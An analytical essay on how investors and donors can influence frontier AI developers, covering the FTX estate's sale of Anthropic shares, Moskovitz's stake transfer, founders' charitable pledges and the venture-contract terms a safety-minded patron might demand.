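Suppose becoming clean would cost a company $20 million and prevent $60 million of harm. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $20, while society as a whole would gain $40 million. If this shareholder values a dollar to other people at only a thousandth of a dollar to themselves, they count that gain as $40,000 and vote for the change. A binding vote would therefore make the company clean if most shareholders care even slightly about others, but not if most care only about themselves.

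Selling requires much more from the same people. A manager who cares only about the share price will clean up only if the objectors' sales reduce the company's value by more than $20 million. But selfish investors buy the shares as they become cheaper, which reverses much of the fall. Broccardo and colleagues find that nobody sells and no company changes unless the most public-spirited investors would pay most of the cleanup cost by themselves. A campaign to sell can also push companies into changes that cost more than the harm they prevent.

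Selling can even undo what voting has achieved. Suppose the company is worth $100 million dirty and $80 million clean, and its shareholders have voted for clean. A bidder offers $90 million, planning to make it dirty again, and threatens to pay less to anyone who holds out. Each small shareholder accepts, including those who voted for clean, because one refusal would hardly affect the result. Tallinn was in a similar position when Google bought DeepMind, since keeping his 1% would not have stopped the sale. American companies now have stronger defences against unwanted bids, but these don't help when the managers want to sell.

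This case for voice holds only if shareholders' votes can change the outcome. Broccardo and colleagues cite Facebook as a company where voice fails, because Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that Anthropic's founders now hold a similar majority on general matters. Broccardo and colleagues also predict that founders who expect shareholders to press for restraint will write rules that give them this control into the charter, although Anthropic's founders say they want protection from shareholders who press for quick profits.

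Exit has one clear advantage, publicity, which the model leaves out and the economists discuss separately. Newspapers may report a shareholder vote twice, when it is announced and when the votes are counted, but they can report a divestment campaign each time a well-known person joins. Studies suggest that consumer boycotts succeed mostly by damaging a company's reputation, not its sales. Exit brings publicity only if outsiders can see and verify it, and publicity can help a bad cause as easily as a good one.

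The model also assumes that everyone knows how much harm a company does. Investors in AI disagree about how dangerous it is, and developers know more than their shareholders about what a new model can do. Broccardo and colleagues think such uncertainty could weaken both exit and voice, but do not say which it would weaken more.

### How FTX's estate sold its stake

FTX, Bankman-Fried's exchange, supplied $500 million of Anthropic's $580 million round in 2022. *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (Axios, 2024) puts Anthropic's value at the time at $3.4 billion. If that figure included the new money, FTX bought nearly 15% of the company. FTX collapsed in November 2022. By January 2024 its bankruptcy estate held about 7.84%, according to *FTX Seeks to Sell 8% Stake in Anthropic for Sake of 'Shareholders'* (2024), so dilution had probably reduced its original share by almost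 half.

In February 2024 the estate asked a bankruptcy court in Delaware for permission to sell its Anthropic stake. Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake* reports that the estate wanted to sell "at different times, and by different means", and planned to begin after Anthropic had finished raising money. This timing suited both sides because they would not be competing for buyers.

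Some creditors worried about their rights, so the lawyers added language to protect them, and Judge John Dorsey approved the plan. The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic* quotes the estate's lawyer, Andrew Dietderich, telling the judge, "We're selling the Anthropic shares as we are selling everything".

The estate told the court in March that it had agreed to sell 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers for $884 million. This was two-thirds of its stake, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. The largest buyer, ATIC Third International Investment Company, agreed to buy 16,664,167 shares for $500 million, according to CoinDesk (2024), which also drew on the court filings. ATIC belongs to Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried once worked, agreed to pay $100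 million for 3.3 million shares. The other buyers included funds connected with Fidelity and the Ford Foundation.

These figures all come to about $30 a share. If the whole stake was still 7.84% of Anthropic, that price valued the company at roughly $17 billion, slightly less than the $18 billion at which it had sought funding the previous December. The estate received about 2.7 times what FTX had paid for the shares it sold.

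The evidence about excluded buyers is weaker because it comes from anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC. According to The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake*, they said Anthropic had ruled out Saudi investors, and one said its executives had cited national security. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* reports that the founders took no part in the sale talks but had the right to reject buyers. They evidently did not use that right to block Abu Dhabi.

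The buyers paid the $884 million to the estate, not Anthropic, and the estate was raising money to repay FTX's customers. The estate gave up little influence by selling, because Bankman-Fried's shares carried no vote. A safety-motivated patron selling the same shares would have had $884 million to spend on reducing the danger, about 29 times Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. The patron would also have needed Anthropic's consent to the buyers, so Anthropic would have had more say than the patron over who got the shares.

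### Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer

Moskovitz and Tuna gave their stake away. Their spokesman told The New York Times, in the report that Jacobine reproduces, that they moved it into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling the shares on the public market. He declined to name the nonprofit. The stake would now be worth billions of dollars.

The transfer took no money from Anthropic and, at least in public, set no condition on its conduct. Moskovitz may have wanted to make his public statements about AI more credible, which would be a better reason for the transfer than putting pressure on the company. He is the largest funder of nonprofits working on AI safety, and he has repeatedly said on social media that AI is advancing too fast. While he stood to gain from Anthropic's growth, anyone who heard him criticise or praise the company could reasonably have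 wondered whether his shares influenced him. Once he had given up the profit, he could call for a slowdown without seeming to protect his own money.

In his November 2026 statement about having invested to promote safety, Moskovitz also said that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". He was asking developers to slow their work, which does not support the claim that he tried to delay Anthropic's public offering. Delaying the offering might not have slowed the research, since Anthropic had raised $65 billion privately a few months before.

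By the standard of *Exit versus Voice*, this exit made little use of publicity. Moskovitz spoke out nearly two years after the transfer, on the day the shares began trading. Outsiders still can't check who controls the nonprofit, whether it has kept the shares or what it will do with the proceeds. If the couple choose how it spends the money, they have given up their private profit but kept a good deal of power over where it goes. They could settle much of this by naming the nonprofit and publishing its policy on selling the shares.

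### Where the profits may go

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values the founders' promise at $112 billion at the offering price. Both amounts move with the value of the company:

| Value of Anthropic | Founders' pledge | Public benefit fund |
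|---|---|---|
| $1.76 trillion, at the close of the first day | $131 billion | $88 billion |
| $1.5 trillion, at the offering price | $112 billion | $75 billion |
| $1 trillion, close to its value in late November | $75 billion | $50 billion |

Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of equity with Class N shares. Many of its roughly 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until the spring of 2027. The company has recorded a non-cash expense for its charitable giving. Weinberg describes this as a cost to shareholders in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. Anthropic can make such gifts by issuing stock, so they need not reduce its research spending.

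A charity that receives Class N shares gets a claim on the profits but almost no say in how the company is run. The founders' voting majority does not depend on how much of the company they own, so they should be able to give away most of their wealth and still control general votes.

AI safety charities will receive only part of this money, and possibly a small part. Pollard describes hopes that it will fund global health, animal welfare and cash payments to poor households, and at least one founder plans to give to a children's savings programme. If 1% of the founders' pledge went to AI safety over ten years, that would be $112 million a year at the offering price, or $75 million if the company's value stayed at $1 trillion. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014.

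Donors may also be slow to give. The historian Benjamin Soskis expects fears about AI to make these donors give with more urgency than earlier ones, but he told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, said that spending charitable money well is hard. A safety charity that hires staff now because of these promises is relying on both the donors' generosity and the share price.

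### Paying critics from the company's value

Suppose an AI safety group spends $5 million a year and gets half of it from people whose wealth is mostly Anthropic stock. If those gifts change in proportion to the company's value, a drop from $1.76 trillion to $1 trillion would cost the group about $1.1 million a year. It would then have to lay off staff or find other donors, even if its work was excellent and nobody had taken offence.

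One small group's criticism would hardly move the share price, so protecting the value of the shares is a weak reason for it to keep quiet. It has more reason to worry about offending donors, many of whom work at Anthropic or have friends there. Even if no donor makes a threat, researchers who know where next year's money comes from may choose to study a different company, or a problem on which Anthropic looks good.

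Even people with no interest in their own salaries could feel a conflict. At the offering price, a law that reduced Anthropic's value by 1% would reduce the founders' pledge by more than $1 billion. Someone who expected that money to save lives in poor countries might sincerely see the loss as a reason to oppose the law. The founders face the same conflict. If a release delay cost Anthropic $12 billion, as in the earlier example, their tenth of the company would lose about $1.2 billion, of which they had meant to keep only about $240 million. The pledge reduces what they would personally lose through restraint, but it also gives them an unselfish reason to avoid restraint, which they may find harder to recognise as a bias than a selfish one.

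Funders already use some rules against conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy disclosed conflicts in its 2017 grant announcement, and the 2026 federal policy on dangerous biology keeps conflicted people out of decisions. Disclosure lets readers discount what a conflicted person says, but it doesn't change that person's incentives. Barring conflicted people from a decision works when others are available to make it, but less well in a field where one company's shareholders may supply much of the money and its staff include many of the experts' friends.

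A charity can remove part of the problem by selling donated shares as soon as it receives them. It then has no financial stake in what the company does next, though it may still hope for another gift. A donor can deal with that hope by giving several years' money at once, in cash, with no right to take it back. Both would give up any later rise in the shares' value, which could be large. Charities that evaluate Anthropic should probably give up that gain, just as a judge should not hold shares in a company that appears in court, but an animal welfare charity has much less reason to do so.

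Some defenders of this money would reply that independent scrutiny needs funding, and that money made from AI can support people who restrain it. Tallinn's policy of spending his profits on AI safety rests on this idea. Moskovitz's example gives it some support, since his early stake in Anthropic did not stop him from telling the company to slow down. But he made his fortune at Facebook, so he can risk offending people in a way that a group with six months of funding cannot.

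Critics were still speaking out in November 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He added that many researchers he knew thought it the company most likely to get everyone killed. Such open criticism is encouraging, but it is early evidence, because most employees could not yet give away their shares. A better test will come after the spring of 2027, when outsiders can compare what safety groups publish about Anthropic before and after its employees become their donors.

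## Terms for an investment in an AI developer

Suppose the founders of a new frontier developer, incorporated in Delaware, offer a safety-motivated investor the whole first series of preferred stock, amounting to 10% of the company, for $100 million. Nobody has signed anything yet, so the investor can still ask for terms, as Musk could have done at OpenAI in 2016.

Lawyers for both sides would probably start from the same free templates, the National Venture Capital Association's *Model Legal Documents*. These include a charter, a stock purchase agreement, an investors' rights agreement, a voting agreement and an agreement on resale. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) cites a finding that 85% of the start-up charters filed in 2022 followed the association's model. The templates protect investors' money, but a patron could adapt them to protect other things.

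| Term | Legal instrument | Decision it would control | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written purpose and a right to sue | Charter of a public benefit corporation, plus a contract | How directors weigh safety against profit | Musk had no gift agreement to show a court |
| Payment in instalments | Stock purchase agreement | Whether the next stage of work gets the investor's money | The Rockefeller Foundation had nothing left to withhold from Lawrence |
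| Veto | Charter or separate contract | Named acts, such as releasing a model's weights | OpenAI moved its staff and technology into a company without needing its donors' consent |
| Directors elected by a trust | Special share and trust agreement | Who runs the company | The ethics board Google promised had no visible power over DeepMind |
| Information and a right to publish | Investors' rights agreement | Whether outsiders hear of a danger | Confidentiality hid whatever Open Philanthropy's board seat achieved |
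| Limits on resale | Resale agreement | Who can buy into the company | DeepMind's early investors could not stop its sale to Google |
| Right to a buyout | Redemption clause in the charter | Whether the investor can take money out | Tallinn could not easily sell his Anthropic shares |

### A purpose the investor can sue over

The charter of a public benefit corporation must name a specific public benefit. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must also weigh the interests of people the company materially affects, but those people cannot sue if the directors get the balance wrong. Stockholders can sue only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million of stock if that is less.

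$2 million was about a millionth of Anthropic's value on its first day of trading. An early investor whose stake had shrunk below 2% might therefore go years without being able to sue, then gain that right on the day the company listed.

Winning such a suit would be difficult because the law protects informed and disinterested directors, and Weiss writes that nobody has ever reported one in Delaware. Unless the charter says otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance properly has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. This matters because Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. The investor could ask for a charter that treats such a failure as disloyalty or bad faith, though good directors might then refuse to serve.

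Concrete promises in a contract would be easier to enforce than a duty to balance competing interests. A judge can more easily tell whether the company sent a model to an outside evaluator 60 days before release than whether its directors gave enough weight to humanity's interests.

The founders could get around a written purpose by changing it. According to teaching materials from AALS (2021), an association of law schools, Delaware once required a two-thirds vote for some changes involving public benefit corporations. The current statute has no such rule, so a majority of the votes is normally enough. An investor can also accidentally sign away the right to sue. Venture financing agreements usually include a promise not to challenge certain sales of the company, and Weiss thinks directors could also ask new investors to waive claims about safety judgements.

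### What five funding rounds do to a 10% stake

If each funding round issues new shares equal to 20% of the enlarged company, existing holders keep four-fifths of their percentage each time. After five rounds, the investor's 10% stake would fall to 10% × 0.8^5, or about 3.3%. The investor would lose a board seat that depended on holding 5% after the fourth round, when the stake would be 4.1%. It could sue alone over the directors' balancing until the eighth round, when its stake would fall to 1.7%.

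The investor could stay at 10% by buying a tenth of every new issue. But if the company's value triples from each round to the next, from $1 billion to $243 billion, this would cost about $7.3 billion, or 73 times the original investment. All of that money would go to the developer, which is a problem for a patron worried about acceleration.

Rights tied to a share class avoid this problem. Later rounds normally create new series instead of adding shares to the first, so an investor who owns the whole first series still casts all of that series' votes even when it owns only 3.3% of the company. NVCA's model charter, the *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, keeps preferred stockholders' special rights in force as long as a stated number of shares is outstanding, whatever percentage of the company they represent.

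Later investors may bargain for a different arrangement. If all five later rounds sold preferred stock and all the preferred stock votes together, the first investor has less than 5% of that vote. Built In's *Founders’ Cheatsheet* explains that investors' vetoes tend to multiply as a company raises more money, and that charters sometimes divide them by series, giving the more valuable series separate control. The first investor therefore needs a separate vote for its own series and a veto over any change to that vote.

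Preferred stock also usually converts to common stock when a company goes public, which ends its special rights. Anthropic's founders and its trust kept their powers because they hold special classes of common stock. A patron who wants to keep a veto after a listing would need a similar class from the start.

### Instalments and vetoes

Venture investors have long paid in instalments to keep some control over a start-up, and the association recently added wording for payments tied to dates or milestones. The investor could pay $25 million at signing and the rest in three parts, each due after an outside evaluator confirms that the company has run agreed safety tests.

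Even very large investors in AI attach conditions to their funding. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a marketplace for private shares, puts Amazon's commitment to Anthropic at up to $33 billion, some of it tied to milestones. Zinner reports that Google's remaining financing is also conditional. But Amazon and Google supply computing power that Anthropic needs, so they are harder to replace than a patron who has only cash. Our hypothetical developer could escape a safety condition by raising the next $25 million from somebody else.

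An investor who wants a quick release can use instalments too. Weiss gives an example in which a safety feature would raise a product's value to society from 5 to 15. A profit-seeking investor threatens to cut off funding unless the company releases the product at once, without the feature. Even directors who care only about the public give in, because a product worth 5 is better than a bankrupt company and no product. If the product would be worth −5 without the feature and 5 with it, the directors let the company fail, and the public loses the safe version. A patron who wants to protect the directors from this pressure needs enough money in reserve to replace the investor's funding.

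A veto can last after the patron has made its final payment. The model charter lists acts that need the consent of a set proportion of preferred stockholders, such as mergers, charter changes and new debt. A patron could extend the list to training a model above a certain size before outsiders have tested it, releasing a model's weights, or giving another company an exclusive licence. The patron should attach the veto to its stock rather than to a board seat, because a director has to serve the company and all its stockholders, while a stockholder can generally vote as it likes.

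Delaware now also lets a company grant consent rights in an ordinary contract with a stockholder. Weiss cautions that courts have not yet settled the limits of such contracts. Directors might conclude that their duty to the company requires them to break the contract and pay damages.

Notes to the model charter describe several ways companies have got around investors' vetoes. One company used a merger to place a new holding company above itself, which turned the investors' preferred stock into common stock in the new company. The court held that their veto did not cover this. In another case, most preferred stockholders voted to convert all the preferred stock to common, and an investor that objected lost its special rights too. The model wording now covers indirect acts such as mergers, and giving the first series a separate vote would address forced conversion.

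In a third case, a company issued debt in breach of an investor's veto, and the court let the debt stand because money could compensate the investor. The model charter therefore offers wording that makes a forbidden act void. That works for debt or stock, but no court can recall a model's weights once people have copied them. To block an irreversible decision such as releasing weights, the investor needs advance notice and enough time to get a court order.

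### Directors chosen by a trust

A trust that elects most of the directors can have the chief executive replaced, whereas a veto can only block decisions. Anthropic's trust is the obvious model, except for its vacant seat and unpublished agreement. An ice cream company provides an older example.

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) found only one company before OpenAI and Anthropic in which self-appointed guardians could override profit-seeking investors on a mission that conflicted sharply with profit. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a separate board, controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors, to protect the brand's social mission. Disputes stayed private for about two decades. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben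 & Jerry's in Israel. During the dispute that followed, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value and its chief executive resigned. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians may do too much as well as too little, and predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. Their evidence is thin because it comes mainly from this case and the dismissal of Altman. Fried also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. A patron may also accept losses to investors for the sake of safety. But Unilever's method would also work on an AI company. If the owners can transfer a model to someone else without the directors' consent, the trust achieves little by electing the directors, so it also needs a veto over such transfers.

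Weiss warns that outside directors may care more about safety but know less about the product. One remedy Weiss suggests is professional guardians who serve several start-ups at once, which would cut the cost for each company and might give the guardians more experience.

### Information, resale and a way out

A public benefit corporation must report to stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but by default it doesn't have to publish the report. Its charter or bylaws can require publication, more frequent reports, and the use of an outside standard. The investor could ask for all three, along with test results and the right to question safety staff directly, since managers can leave their doubts out of a written report.

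The right to publish needs an exception to the usual confidentiality clause. The exception could let the investor announce that the company had missed a safety condition without revealing technical details. It helps to put the condition in the charter because the charter is public, as Wilson Sonsini explains. Investors' rights agreements are usually private, as Anthropic's is.

Resale agreements commonly give the company and its investors the first chance to buy shares a founder wants to sell. A patron could add a ban on certain buyers. Other agreements control when founders can sell. According to *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic's founders can sell up to 29% of their holdings after the company reports its first-quarter earnings, though within a week of the listing they had already filed to sell $1.96 billion of shares.

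A rival can also get much of what it wants from a laboratory by hiring its people, which limits on selling shares do not prevent. Axios' *Venture capital faces new challenge from AI founders* (2025) reports that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, left for Meta after investors had put $2 billion into the start-up.

A buyout right would require the company to buy back the investor's shares if it broke a safety promise. Unlike a sale to another investor, this takes cash away from the developer. But a Delaware company can redeem shares only if it would remain solvent, and a young developer may have spent the money on computing. A $100 million refund would barely affect a rich one. If the price were instead based on the company's current value, buying back a 3.3% stake in a private company worth $1 trillion would cost $33 billion. The investor would then profit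 from finding a breach, so an independent arbitrator should decide whether one had occurred.

### Founders can choose another investor

Founders who see this list of terms may choose another investor. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026) describes founders of sought-after AI companies obtaining board control, ten votes per share and vetoes of their own, while reducing their investors' vetoes. Some win such concessions in the first institutional round or even earlier. The law firm stresses that these deals are confined to a narrow slice of the market and that most start-ups still accept standard terms, but a promising frontier developer is likely to be in that slice.

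Strict terms may only change who invests, because founders who need restraining can take money from someone who sets no conditions. The founders who accept may be those who would have been careful anyway, since they lose least by agreeing. Their promises still have some value, because careful founders can change their minds or lose control of the company. The patron also learns something if founders who talk a lot about safety refuse a modest veto.

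Founders may gladly accept a weak version of these terms. Weiss suggests that unusual structures like OpenAI's and Anthropic's may be better understood as advertising a commitment to safety than as enforcing it. An investor can guard against weak terms by asking which of the company's planned decisions each one would change.

A developer also has decent reasons to refuse such terms. Venture investors look at dozens of companies for each one they back, and Weiss argues that an unusual structure may put them off or lead them to demand a lower price. A careful developer that cannot raise its next round may lose to a careless competitor.

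The investor can cover some of this cost. If the founders think the terms would cost existing holders $30 million, the investor could accept 7% for its $100 million instead of 10%, which leaves those holders with another 3% of a $1 billion company. The investor's stake would then fall below 2%, the minimum needed to sue, in the sixth round instead of the eighth.

The patron has the most leverage when the company has no revenue and few other offers, as Anthropic did in 2021, or when the founders want the patron's endorsement. Several investors asking for the same terms would have more leverage than one. If three investors would otherwise each have bought a third of the series, the founders could not use one's offer to get easier terms from another, and losing all three would delay the work more than losing one. The three would lose this advantage if a fourth investor could replace all their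 money.

Joint terms could also become standard. Goodwin expects terms that appear in enough prominent deals to spread, because founders and their lawyers cite precedent. The association's model charter could spread them faster. If the charter included an optional safety veto, a patron could ask for one without making the company look strange to later investors, and founders would have to explain why they wanted it removed.

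### Other ways to use $100 million

A veto helps only if the company faces a dangerous decision that the veto covers, the investor hears of it in time, the company can't get around the veto, and the investor is willing to use it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chances of these, each given the ones before, are 30%, 70%, 40% and 60%. The veto then works about 5% of the time, while the patron in the earlier example of acceleration needed an 11% chance of influence for the good to outweigh the harm. Better information rights might raise the chance of hearing in time from 70% to 95%, and better drafting might raise the chance that the company can't get around the veto from 40% to 65%. Together these changes would just get the investor to 11%, but neither would be enough alone, so one good clause may not justify an investment.

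The best argument for abstaining is that the developer gets neither the patron's money nor their endorsement, and the patron stays free to criticise it. Wei Dai declined to invest in Anthropic partly for such reasons. Fried and Reiter argue that unguarded rivals will rush to take any business a guarded company gives up, which is another reason to doubt what an investor could achieve. But a patron who abstains learns nothing from the inside, and another investor may supply the money without conditions.

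An abstainer who wants wealth that grows with AI, as Tallinn does, can buy existing shares in listed companies, which gives developers almost no new money. But those shares are unlikely to multiply in value the way an early stake can. If the developer became worth $100 billion, the 3.3% stake would be worth $3.3 billion, enough for 33 grants of $100 million. That potential return is the best financial argument for investing, and it holds even if the investor has no influence.

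Funding outside evaluators is a more dependable use of the same sum. At $400,000 a year each, including computing, $100 million would pay for 25 researchers for ten years. Their tests would be useful whichever developer led, and they would have no shares to protect. They could not stop a release, and a developer could refuse them access. But Anthropic has said it will let evaluators work inside the company, so a patron may not need equity to secure that access. When many investors are competing to join a funding round and the founders would reject most of the listed terms, funding evaluators is probably the better choice.

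*There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* argues for investing in companies that work on safety itself, which could attract private capital that safety research does not get now. The risk is that their best customers would be frontier developers, who might use the products to release models faster.

Supporting regulation directly addresses the bargaining problem, because founders cannot avoid a general rule by choosing a more lenient investor. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose legally requiring AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. Fried and Reiter also doubt that regulators can count on most companies to install guardians voluntarily. Weiss wants officials to look past formal structures to who actually holds power, which suggests a committee would need real authority over releases.

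A campaign for regulation may produce nothing, or a rule that companies later weaken. Even the terms that two attorneys general negotiated with OpenAI in 2025 may not last. Fried told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to change the agreement.
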